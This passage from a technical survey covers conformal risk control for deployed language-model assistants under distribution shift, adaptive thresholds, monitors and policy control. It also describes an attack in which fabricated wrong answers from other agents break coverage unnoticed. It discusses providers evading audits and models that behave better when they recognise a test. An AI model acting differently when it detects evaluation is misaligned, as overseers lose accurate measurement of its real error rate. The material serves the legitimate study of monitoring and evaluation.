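If the company keeps marking a few questions every week, its newest cases probably resemble tomorrow's better than its oldest ones do. Barber and colleagues let the user give each calibration case a weight between 0 and 1, fixed in advance. Farinhas and colleagues extended the method from coverage to any loss that never rises with caution. With N for the sum of the weights and R̂(λ) for the weighted average of the calibration losses, the rule picks the least cautious λ for which

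(N/(N+1)) · R̂(λ) + B/(N+1) ≤ α.

If every weight is 1, this is ordinary conformal risk control. The guarantee becomes

risk ≤ α + B · (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ)/(N+1),

where dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of all the cases changes when case i and the new case swap places. For independent cases, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions that produced these two cases.

A common choice is to multiply each case's weight by 0.99 for each step back in time. Suppose the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 with each new question. The risk can then exceed its limit by up to 5 percentage points with 500 equally weighted cases, but by up to 2 points with the decaying weights. The decaying weights also make the calibration set effectively smaller. They add up to only about 98, so at a 5% limit the weighted number of failures can be at most about 4, compared with 24 for equal weights.

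After a sudden change, the same weights help only gradually, as the company marks new cases. If it has marked k cases since the change, the excess is at most 0.99ᵏ, which is 37% after 100 cases and 5% after 300. With no marked cases from after the change, weighting can't help. If the company pushed all the weights towards zero, only the imaginary worst case would count, and the assistant would have to hand over every question.

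To run the method, the user needs only a rough idea of which cases to trust more, not the distances. But the guarantee includes the distances, so nobody can calculate its numerical value without assuming how fast the data change. If nothing has changed, all the distances are zero and the original guarantee holds, whatever weights the user fixed.

Barber and colleagues compared weighted and unweighted calibration on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. The transfers were noisier in the middle of the period than at the beginning and end. With a 90% target, the unweighted method covered 85.2% of the true values. The weighted method covered 89.0%, and its intervals were about 7% wider. After the researchers shuffled the records to make them exchangeable, the unweighted method covered 89.9%, so the order of the records had caused the shortfall.

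Farinhas and colleagues found a similar result for a different loss, the share of true labels that a prediction set misses. With the limit set at 20%, the unweighted rule had an average loss of 24.6% on simulated data with two sudden changes, and the weighted rule had 19.6%. With gradual drift, the averages were 22.5% and 18.2%.

### Correcting for changed inputs

When only the inputs have changed, the company may not need any new marked answers. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration case by a likelihood ratio:

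w(x) = (how often x occurs among new cases)/(how often x occurs among calibration cases).

In the earlier example, the share of questions about the old version went from 5% to 20%, so each of those cases gets a weight of 4. The others fell from 95% to 80% and get 0.84. At the January threshold, the 500 calibration cases contain 25 questions about the old version with 6 failures, and 475 others with 19. The unweighted failure rate is 25/500, or 5%. The weighted one is

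(6 × 4 + 19 × 0.84)/500 = 8%,

which is the joint error that the company would see in June. The weights thus show that the threshold is now too lenient, and the company can raise it using only January's marked answers. (The full rule also adds the imaginary worst case, with the weight of the new question.)

The method requires knowing the ratio, and it assumes that the right answer to each question hasn't changed. Every kind of question asked in deployment must also occur in the population behind the calibration set. If the company launches a product in May, reweighting January questions can't account for questions about that product.

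The likelihood ratio between deployment and calibration inputs can be estimated without labels by training a classifier to tell the two apart. If the classifier gives an input probability p of coming from deployment, the input's weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighting on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a test set deliberately tilted towards certain conditions. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases. Weighting by the true ratio raised coverage to 90.8%, and weighting by an estimated ratio raised it to 91.0%.

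Those measurements had only five features. Text questions can vary in far more ways, so estimating the ratio for them is probably much harder. A bad estimate can also break the guarantee when deployment matches calibration, which weights fixed in advance can't do.

Uneven weights make the result noisier as well. A rough measure of how many equally weighted cases the data are worth is

(w₁ + … + wₙ)²/(w₁² + … + wₙ²).

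For the company this gives about 339 cases instead of 500. A bound based only on the largest weight would be far too pessimistic. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example where a rare kind of input becomes about 21 times as common and everything else becomes 1% rarer. Using the largest weight there effectively divides the size of the calibration set by about 21. The paper derives a better bound from the variance of the weights and their average over the part of the new population where they are highest.

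The mix of right answers can also change. Suppose a faulty release makes login faults more common, but customers still describe them the same way. This is called label shift, and the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues handles it by weighting each calibration case according to how much more common its true label has become. The company then has to find out the new label frequencies, which it can't read directly from unlabeled complaints.

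Neither correction helps if the refund policy or the model changes, because the failures in the calibration set reflect the old policy or model. Reweighting old answers cannot show how a new model would have replied.

### Wrong answers from other agents

Hu and Su (2026) demonstrated in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* that changing the context can do as much damage as changing the model. They calibrated language models that answered multiple-choice questions alone, then showed them the same questions with answers attributed to invented agents.

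The main test used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two question sets, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. The score for each option was one minus the probability the model assigned to it, so the method needed token probabilities. The threshold was set so that 90% of prediction sets would contain the right answer.

When all the other agents gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. When they disagreed with one another, or all gave the right answer, coverage rose to about 94%. In one run, pressure from unanimously wrong agents pushed the right answer out of the set in 19.8% of cases and brought it in in 3.2%. The difference is the 16.6 points of coverage lost in that run. (By the total variation bound, the two distributions of scores must have been at least 0.166 apart, although the questions were identical.)

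In a broader test with six models and seven kinds of task, coverage fell to 69.8%. The size of the drop depended on the target. In the main test, coverage fell to 86.4% with a 95% target, but it didn't fall with a 99% target because the sets contained almost every option anyway.

Coverage fell further than average on the questions for which a user most needs a prediction set. Hu and Su also combined the four models by averaging their probabilities and looked at a band of questions on which the combined system had little confidence in the right answer, but just enough to include it in the prediction set. Coverage in this band fell from 87% to 47%, while overall coverage was still 76%.

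An attacker can hide the damage even better by interfering with only a few questions. Hu and Su applied pressure to the tenth of questions on which the system reported the least confidence, which they could pick without knowing the right answers. Coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%. Overall coverage fell from 90.1% to 86.0%, a drop that a company watching only the average could easily mistake for noise.

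The failure also affected the decision to hand over a question. Under one published rule, the system acts alone if the prediction set has a single answer and otherwise asks a person. Among questions where pressure turned the combined system's top answer from right to wrong, 12.1% had a set containing only the wrong answer, so nobody would have checked them. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested and the most confident when answering alone, the figure was 71.4%.

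#### Why the usual repairs failed

Likelihood-ratio weighting changes nothing here. Each question is as common in deployment as it was in calibration, so every weight is 1.

Counting the other agents' messages as part of the input doesn't make reweighting work, because the calibration set has no cases with such messages to give more weight to. Collecting some wouldn't settle the matter. The ratio requires a fixed distribution of new cases, but, as Hu and Su point out, an attacker can change the messages after seeing how the defender has calibrated.

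A separate threshold for each model didn't solve the problem either. These are the coverage rates under pressure with a 90% target:

| Model | Own threshold |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72% |
| Mistral-7B | 74% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90% |

When all four models shared one threshold, Llama seemed immune to pressure, at 99.3%. The other models often gave the right answer a probability near zero, which made the shared threshold very lenient and raised Llama's result. Separate thresholds removed this advantage and helped Qwen, which had been at 34%. But each threshold was still calibrated on a model answering alone, so it couldn't account for the effect of pressure. Separate thresholds worked much better with a 95% target, bringing Qwen to about 90% and Mistral to about 88%.

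#### What recalibration cost

Calibrating on answers given under pressure restored the guarantee. Overall coverage for the combined system returned to 90.0%, and coverage in the low-confidence band rose from 47.4% to 83.9%. But the sets grew from an average of 2.4 of the four options to 3.1, and a set that rules out only one option isn't much use.

The system then acted alone on 3.6% of questions. Hu and Su compare this with 44.6% for the original system without pressure, but pressure accounts for most of that drop, since the system under pressure acted alone on 9.2% of questions even with the old threshold.

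Recalibration also assumes that the defender knows what pressure to expect. A company that runs several agents can record their normal conversations and calibrate on those. This would cover honest mistakes by the other agents, but the company can't record conversations with an attacker who hasn't acted yet.

A stress test can help with choosing a model. Gemma and Qwen-7B were about equally confident when answering alone, but pressure cut the average probability of the right answer by 0.15 for Gemma and by 0.75 for Qwen-7B. Hu and Su found that how often a model switched its answer under pressure predicted its coverage fairly well, even when they measured the two on different tasks. The model's accuracy and confidence when answering alone did not predict it well. Each comparison included only six models, so the results support a rough ranking but not a safe cutoff.

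The reported results all use token probabilities, so they don't directly show what happens to a score computed from text. A score based on agreement between samples would probably become less reliable too, since a model that adopts the other agents' wrong answer may well repeat it in every sample.

### Models that change without notice

A company that rents a model has to trust that the model hasn't changed. Providers offer version names that are supposed to always refer to the same model, but according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, customers have no practical way to check that they do.

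*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists several changes to deployed models in 2025. Three times, someone deployed altered instructions for the version of Grok on X. Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

The total variation bound is useful here because d is at most the share of affected requests. If 16% of requests get a faulty answer, d is at most 0.16, and a controller with a 5% limit could have had a joint error of up to 21% at that peak. The actual error was probably much lower, since a degraded model still gets many answers right. But a customer would have learned the 16% figure only afterwards, from the provider.

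*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model served by one of 10 providers, every hour for more than four months. It found nine likely changes at Fireworks in a combined 4.1 years of tracking, or about one every five and a half months per endpoint, and 11 at Chutes in a combined 13 years. The test sends the single letter "x", asks for one token and checks whether the average log probabilities have changed. It can detect a single step of further training and would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but it needs log probabilities, which most endpoints don't return.

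Chauvin and colleagues developed a test that uses only the text. At the lowest temperature, the setting with the least randomness, a model nearly always starts its reply to a prompt with the same token. Some prompts leave two tokens almost exactly tied, so the first token varies from one request to the next. A tiny change in the model breaks the tie, after which one of the tokens stops appearing. The test works as follows:

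1. Send many random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature.
2. Keep the prompts that produced different first tokens, and sample these more often to record which tokens appear.
3. Send the same prompts again later and compare.

For most of the 131 endpoints tested, finding suitable prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests. On a benchmark of small, deliberate changes to open models, the test did about as well as the one that uses log probabilities. It cost a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method.

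Ordinary text can reveal a change as well. *You've Changed* (2025) compares the statistics of text a model wrote at different times. The method can also detect changes in output caused by subtle prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in the input.

If any of these tests raises an alarm, the risk controller's old threshold is no longer justified. The company should become more cautious and mark new answers, even if the new model is better. (Adjusting the threshold continuously as feedback arrives is a different approach with its own guarantees.) The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the model is unchanged. A provider could add an instruction that affects only questions about refunds, and a test that sends the letter "x" might never detect it.

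### Tests that someone can recognise

All these checks assume that the provider treats test prompts like any others. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could spot unusual audit prompts and send them to the model it claims to serve, while customers get a cheaper one. Random prompts at the lowest temperature, repeated every week, seem easy to spot. The paper's test samples one response per prompt and ranks it among many responses from a trusted copy of the model. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The auditor needs a trusted copy, so the method suits open-weight models.

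This problem can arise even when the provider is honest, because the model itself may respond to signs of a test, such as an invented company name or an unusually tidy task. Experiments by Hu and Su show how much the text around a question can change the answer, and signs of a test are part of that text.

An assistant that is more accurate when it recognises a test would undermine calibration in a way that more data can't fix. Suppose it gets 2% of questions wrong when it recognises a test and 12% wrong otherwise. The company calibrates on 500 questions from an obvious test and finds about 10 wrong answers. Because this is below its 5% limit, it lets the assistant answer every question. Customers then get wrong answers 12% of the time. Calibrating on 50,000 questions from the same test would only give a more precise estimate of the 2% error rate.

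If a model detects every calibration test and behaves differently with customers, weighting the calibration data doesn't help, because the data contain no examples of how it behaves with customers. If it detects only some of the tests, the data mix the two behaviours. Suppose its error rate is 2% on tests it detects and 12% on the rest, where it behaves as it does with customers. If it detects 80% of the tests, the measured error rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%, which is still under the limit.

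The best remedy is to draw the calibration set from real traffic. The assistant answers customers as usual, and afterwards the company picks 500 of those questions at random and has employees mark the answers. Because the questions are picked after they are answered, neither the model nor the provider can treat them differently from the rest. During this period, employees can check each answer before it goes out, as long as nothing reveals the checks to the model.

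A company can't sample real traffic before it has any, and a random sample will seldom contain rare harms. Testers then have to invent cases or collect them deliberately, and a model is most likely to recognise those cases as tests.

### Do auditors need to look inside the model?

Some people conclude from this that a serious audit can't rely on outputs alone, and they can cite the proof in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* about harms that depend on rarely tested conditions. An auditor with access to activations might find a signal that appears when the model treats a case as a test, and could then discount those cases.

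A signal that the model recognises a test is just another score, and someone has to check that it measures what the auditor thinks it measures. Suppose a model recognises 800 of 1,000 test questions as tests, and makes 16 mistakes on those and 24 on the other 200. If a detector flags 90% of the recognised questions and nothing else, and the auditor discards what it flags, 280 questions remain with about 26 mistakes, an error rate of 9.1%.

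This estimate is much closer to the true 12% than the 4% obtained from outputs alone, so internal access helps. The estimate is still too low, however. To correct it, the auditor would have to know that the detector misses a tenth of the cases where the model recognises the test. That requires examples where someone has established whether the model recognised the test. Blatant tests are the obvious source of such examples, but a detector that works on them may miss subtler recognition. It may also stop working when the provider updates the model.

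More access to a model doesn't necessarily make a guarantee more robust. The controllers that failed under peer pressure used token probabilities, which many customers can't get, and they failed because nobody had calibrated them on models under that pressure. For the company's assistant, which has plenty of ordinary traffic, 500 newly marked answers would probably help more than access to the weights. The case for internal access is strongest before deployment and for rare, severe harms, where no random sample of real cases would be enough.

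## Can feedback after deployment keep the risk under control?

The company's January threshold may no longer be valid in June. But customer complaints and employees' checks of answers provide new labels after deployment, and the company can use each one to adjust the threshold.

### Adjusting after every case

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a simple rule for doing this with prediction sets. The method keeps a working miss rate αₜ, which may differ from the limit α. For case t, it builds the set that split conformal prediction would give for a limit of αₜ. When the true answer arrives, it updates

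αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. A lower αₜ means a larger set, so the system becomes more cautious after a miss and slightly less cautious after a hit.

Suppose the company quotes intervals for repair times with a 10% limit and uses γ = 0.005, the value in Gibbs and Candès's experiments. A miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005:

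| Case | αₜ | Result | αₜ₊₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | Miss | 0.0955 |
| 2 | 0.0955 | Hit | 0.0960 |
| 3 | 0.0960 | Hit | 0.0965 |
| 4 | 0.0965 | Miss | 0.0920 |

Nine hits cancel one miss, so αₜ can only hold steady if about one interval in ten misses.

The guarantee follows from the fact that αₜ can't wander far. If it drops below 0, the set contains every possible answer, so the next case is a hit and αₜ rises. If it exceeds 1, the set is empty, so the next case is a miss and αₜ falls. Every step is smaller than γ, so αₜ stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over n cases gives

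αₙ₊₁ − α₁ = γ(nα − number of misses),

and since the left-hand side is bounded,

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γn).

In the example, the miss rate is within 18 percentage points of the limit after 1,000 cases and within 1.8 points after 10,000. The proof assumes nothing about the data, so the long-run miss rate would approach 10% even if an adversary picked every case and the score were useless.

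Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on stock volatility and on county results from the 2020 US presidential election, both with a 90% coverage target. With a fixed level, coverage for Fannie Mae shares strayed far from the target in the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive level kept it close. In the election test, counties reported from east to west, and coverage with the fixed level dropped at each change of time zone. Even with the adaptive rule, coverage depended on the score, and it swung much more widely when they stopped scaling the volatility errors by the predicted volatility.

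### What a long-run average leaves open

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it covers only the average over the stream. A controller that returned every possible answer nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time would also miss exactly 10% of cases. The guarantee therefore doesn't limit the chance that the next customer's interval will be wrong. Gibbs and Candès show that the miss probability at a given step is close to the limit on average, but only in a simplified model where the environment changes slowly.

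Starting from αₜ = 0.10, the company could still quote 23 wrong intervals in a row before αₜ dropped below 0. With γ = 0.05 it would take only three, but a single miss would then cut αₜ from 0.10 to 0.055, and the intervals would keep swinging between too wide and too narrow. The rule also requires the true answer to each case before the next update. Repairs that take days would delay those answers, and Gibbs and Candès left delayed feedback as an open problem.

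The assistant needs a version for abstention. It answers when its score is at least λ, so λ has to rise after an error:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + γ(Lₜ − α).

Here Lₜ is 1 if the assistant answered and was wrong, and 0 otherwise. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the company keeps λ from falling below 0, the same addition shows that the average joint error exceeds α by at most (1 + γ − λ₁)/(γn). Because a handover has zero loss, this rule needs labels only for the answers that customers receive. But it doesn't control the error rate among answered cases, which can be far higher if the assistant answers few questions.

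### Monitors that stay valid whenever one looks

Instead of adjusting the threshold, the company could test regularly whether the risk is still within the limit. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate is unsuitable for this, because running it on fresh data every week for a year would give a 93% chance of at least one false alarm.

The betting approach that Kotte used for calibration solves this problem. This time the gambler bets that the assistant's error rate is above 5%, again starting with $1. Each wrong answer multiplies the money by 2.9 and each right one by 0.9. If the error rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is

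0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1,

so the game is fair, and if the rate is lower, the gambler loses on average. A gambler who stops on reaching $10 still has at most $1 in expectation, which is why the chance of ever getting there is at most 1 in 10. This is Ville's inequality, and the money in a fair game is called a test martingale. The company can therefore check it after every answer and raise an alarm at $10.

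Three wrong answers among the first 11 are enough to raise the alarm, since 2.9³ × 0.9⁸ = 10.5. If the error rate is 20% from the start, the alarm typically comes after about 18 answers. After months of good performance, the gambler has almost no money left, and the monitor would take far longer to detect a change. A practical monitor therefore restarts from time to time and divides the allowed false-alarm probability among the restarts.

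This monitor needs labels only for released answers, but it detects harm only after it has happened. To certify a threshold, the gambler has to bet against the claim that the risk is too high, as in calibration. If conditions can change during the betting, winning is evidence only that the risk was acceptable in at least one round, and it may be too high now.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) therefore adds assumptions about how fast things change. It considers specialist models that an organisation keeps training on its own data, with an automatic verifier that marks each output as pass or fail. The method is useful only when the verdict comes after the decision to release, because otherwise the organisation could block every failure. It runs a separate bet for each of 15 thresholds and uses the most lenient threshold whose bet has won. The score is based on how many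 of five sampled answers agree, so computing it requires only the model's text output.

The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error among released outputs stays below α plus a margin at all times. The margin includes an allowance for drift and a term that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of outputs released. The proof assumes that more lenient thresholds have higher error rates, that safe thresholds stay safe between restarts apart from limited drift, and that the drift allowance is large enough. The constants are unspecified, but even if the main one were 1, the margin at δ = 0.05 would be about 22 percentage points after 100 released outputs and 2.3 points after 10,000. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the limit in the paper's motivating example, a hospital whose contract allows a failure rate of at most 5% at every moment.

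The tests covered 480 streams from eight benchmarks, 160 streams in adversarial orders, and 10,300 rounds with models that were still training. Of the ten methods compared, only this one met the paper's validity criterion in every setting without refusing to answer.

### The transfer tests

Kotte tested both approaches under an abrupt change. Each of 16 runs used a threshold calibrated on one dataset and deployed on another, for example from news articles to social media posts, or from trivia to questions typed into Google. The limit on average loss among released outputs was 10%. Fourteen runs exceeded it with a fixed threshold, and 14 also did with an adaptive threshold at each of seven step sizes. No run exceeded it with a monitor that received labels for every case, including withheld ones.

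The adaptive result comes with a problem. Kotte's system releases an output when its score is at least λ, but the printed update is

λₜ = λₜ₋₁ + γ(α − lossₜ),

which lowers λ after a large loss and so releases more. The accompanying explanation describes the same direction. This sign is right for the αₜ of Gibbs and Candès, which has to fall after a miss, but wrong for a threshold that has to rise.

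The results suggest that the experiments used the printed sign. In one run on social media posts, with 1,287 cases and γ = 0.01, a model with an average loss of 0.53 released 99% of its outputs, so its joint loss was about 0.52. With the sign corrected, the average joint loss could have been at most about 0.18, provided the threshold could rise above the highest score. Larger steps also led to less abstention, although a working rule would have needed to abstain more.

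So these runs provide little evidence about adaptive conformal inference. A corrected rule might well have exceeded the limit too, because it controls the joint loss, whereas Kotte's limit applies only to released outputs. Kotte also reports an earlier experiment with a milder shift, in which the adaptive rule reduced violations from 15 of 25 configurations to one, but the sign problem makes that result hard to interpret.

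The monitor had a perfect record because its average abstention rate was 100% to two decimal places. A system that released no outputs would have done equally well. Every model had an average loss of at least 0.40 on its new dataset, so the abstention floor alone ruled out answering every input, and the monitor could certify nothing. In a better test, which set a 40% limit on one of the same transfers, the monitor released 56% of the outputs and stayed within the limit.

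#### What the monitor bounds

Kotte's theorem concerns all past cases that scored at or above one fixed threshold. Each case had an expected loss, given the history and its score. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of these expected losses never exceeds the monitor's upper bound, however the data change. This guarantee is narrower than Kotte's description of the monitor as controlling the risk of released outputs under arbitrary shift.

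This is an average over the past at one fixed threshold. It doesn't cover the next case or the outputs that customers received, which may have gone out under many different thresholds. Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 right answers above a threshold, then the refund policy changes and every answer after that is wrong. With a 10% limit, δ = 0.10 and only this one threshold to monitor, Kotte's formula lets through 61 wrong answers in a row before it withdraws the threshold. The bound holds throughout, because 61 errors in 1,061 cases is less than 6%.

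### Labels for released answers only

Many systems get feedback on whether an answer was right only if a customer received it. Kotte argues that when data can shift arbitrarily, no method with only this feedback can keep the error rate among released outputs within the limit at all times. In the proof, an adversary waits for the first released output and makes it wrong. The error rate is then 100%, and a method can avoid this only by releasing nothing.

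The argument is correct, but it doesn't depend on the missing labels. The same adversary defeats a monitor that has received every earlier label, because each case must be released or withheld before its label is known. Full feedback therefore doesn't avoid the impossibility, contrary to what Kotte suggests.

Missing labels cause a different problem. If a bad week pushes the threshold up to 0.9, the company no longer learns whether answers with a score of 0.8 have become reliable again. To find out, it has to release some of them, and some may be wrong. A rule that updates only after answered questions could even push λ above every score. The assistant would then answer nothing, so the company would get no new labels and λ would stay too high.

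In *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, Lee, Jung and Park (2025) handle this by choosing the threshold at random in each round, favoring thresholds that have performed better. This makes abstention a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees only the result of that pick. Here, one result can inform many thresholds. If the system releases an answer with a score of 0.8 and the answer is wrong, every threshold up to 0.8 would have allowed the same mistake.

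They prove that the number of errors beyond the permitted share grows at most in proportion to √n over n rounds. This holds even if an adversary chooses each question after seeing all earlier rounds, as long as it can't see the current random threshold. If the constant were 1, there would be at most about 100 excess errors in 10,000 rounds. Those 100 errors would add 2 percentage points to the error rate among answered questions if 5,000 were answered, but 20 points if only 500 were. Lee and colleagues say that strict control isn't possible in general. In question-answering tests with GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1, the method kept the error near its target under both shifting and adversarial conditions.

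So labels for released answers are enough for a long-run guarantee, but the guarantee covers only what the feedback measures. If the feedback comes from a thumbs-down button, a wrong answer that the customer believes counts as a success.

The software company can get more feedback than these analyses assume. When the assistant withholds a draft, an employee answers the question, and comparing the two replies gives a label for little extra work. Released answers still need checking, and the company can have employees mark a random sample of them. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes a certificate that uses labels for only some cases to put an upper bound on the error among answered cases in a recent window. The bound remains valid however often someone checks it.

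### When an agent changes its own data

The company's agent can change, just as its customers and suppliers can. For example, the agent might learn from experience and start issuing refunds more often. The old records contain few refunds, so they provide little evidence of how the new agent will perform.

Prinster and colleagues address this with conformal policy control. A policy here is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The method starts with a safe policy π₀, whose risk is known to be within the limit, and a new policy π that promises better results. It mixes them by capping how much more likely the new policy can make any action:

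π_β(a | x) ∝ min(π(a | x), β · π₀(a | x)).

The symbol ∝ means that the capped values are rescaled to add up to 1. A very small β gives back the safe policy and a very large one gives the new policy. Suppose handovers go wrong 1% of the time, credits 10% and refunds 30%:

| Policy | Hand over | Credit | Refund | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90% | 8% | 2% | 2.3% |
| β = 2 | 60% | 32% | 8% | 6.2% |
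| β = 10 | 43% | 29% | 29% | 11.9% |
| New | 30% | 20% | 50% | 17.3% |

The company doesn't know the risks in the last column, so it estimates them from the safe policy's records. At β = 2, refunds are four times as likely as under the safe policy, so each recorded refund counts four times. This is likelihood-ratio weighting again, applied to actions instead of questions. The method tries values of β from small to large, includes the unseen next case in each estimate at the maximum loss, and stops before the estimate exceeds the limit. The agent can then draw actions from one of the two policies and reject some at random, so that the rest follow the capped probabilities.

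The expected loss is then at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one calibration case is replaced by another. With B = 1, a 10% limit and ε = 0.05, the risk could reach 14.5%. The guarantee assumes that the mix of situations stays the same and only the policy changes.

The theorem also assumes exact weights. After several updates, each policy depends on what earlier ones did, and the exact weights require a sum over every possible order of the cases. Twenty cases have more than 2 × 10¹⁸ orders. Prinster and colleagues use approximate weights in practice, which the theorem doesn't cover.

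Researchers tested policy control in two main settings. One was active learning, where a program chooses which records to label next and must avoid forbidden ones. On three datasets, the share of forbidden choices stayed within a 20% limit while prediction errors fell, and sometimes the controlled program learned better than the uncontrolled one. In the other setting, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem modelled on molecule design. Without control, over 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules. Moderate control, with limits above 60%, also slightly improved the best sequence found, because the model wasted fewer attempts. Those limits are far looser than the 5% a support company might want.

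#### A guarantee for the policy in use

Conformal policy control guarantees that risk stays within the limit only on average over calibration data, so a particular deployed policy can exceed it. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim to keep the risk within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ in each round.

The approximate weights come from a table with a row for each policy and a column for each recorded case. Each cell holds the probability that the policy would take the action recorded in that case. The Sinkhorn algorithm rescales the rows and columns in turn until each adds to 1, and the last row gives the weights for the next policy.

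Because the method chooses among candidates by their estimated risk, it also needs a margin that covers the largest underestimate of any candidate's risk. Guo and colleagues simulate this largest underestimate by multiplying each case's contribution to the estimation error by a random number, and they repeat this many times. A candidate passes if its estimated risk plus the margin is within the limit, and if none passes, the agent uses a known safe policy. The guarantee holds only as the number of rounds approaches infinity, and it requires a finite list of candidates and further conditions on how the policies develop.

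In experiments on breast cancer diagnosis, stock investment and safety questions for a language model, the method had the lowest risk of the methods compared and kept risk within the limit as often as required. In a fourth test, on false claims in a language model's medical answers, it was less cautious than Learn then Test and still met the limit often enough. But only the diagnosis and investment policies learned from their own data. The safety questions used a fixed sequence of model versions and the medical test had no policy updates, so neither language-model test shows whether the method can handle an agent that changes its own data.

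### Action probabilities for a model known only through its text

Both methods require the probability of each recorded action under each policy. Prinster and colleagues assume that the agent can compute these probabilities. A company that gets only text from an API can't, so these methods aren't black-box for that company in the sense used here.

With a short menu of actions, the company could estimate the probabilities by sampling, but the weights could be imprecise because they divide by the safe policy's probabilities, which are often small. If the company samples that policy 200 times and sees four refunds, the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. If the new policy issues refunds half the time, the weight of a recorded refund could then be from about 10 to 90. The company would also need continued access to every older version of the model. Sampling doesn't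 work for free text, because a particular long reply may never occur twice.

Prinster and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio directly when the probabilities can't be computed. A classifier could do this, as it can for changed inputs, but its errors would carry over into the weights. Neither paper tests this approach for a text-only model.

The company has a better option if it keeps the same model and changes only its own software. Suppose the model proposes an action, and the company's program accepts it or hands the case over with a probability that the company sets. The chance that the model makes a given proposal is the same under the old and new settings, so it cancels out of the ratio, leaving only the company's own probabilities, which it knows exactly. This chance no longer cancels once the provider replaces the model.
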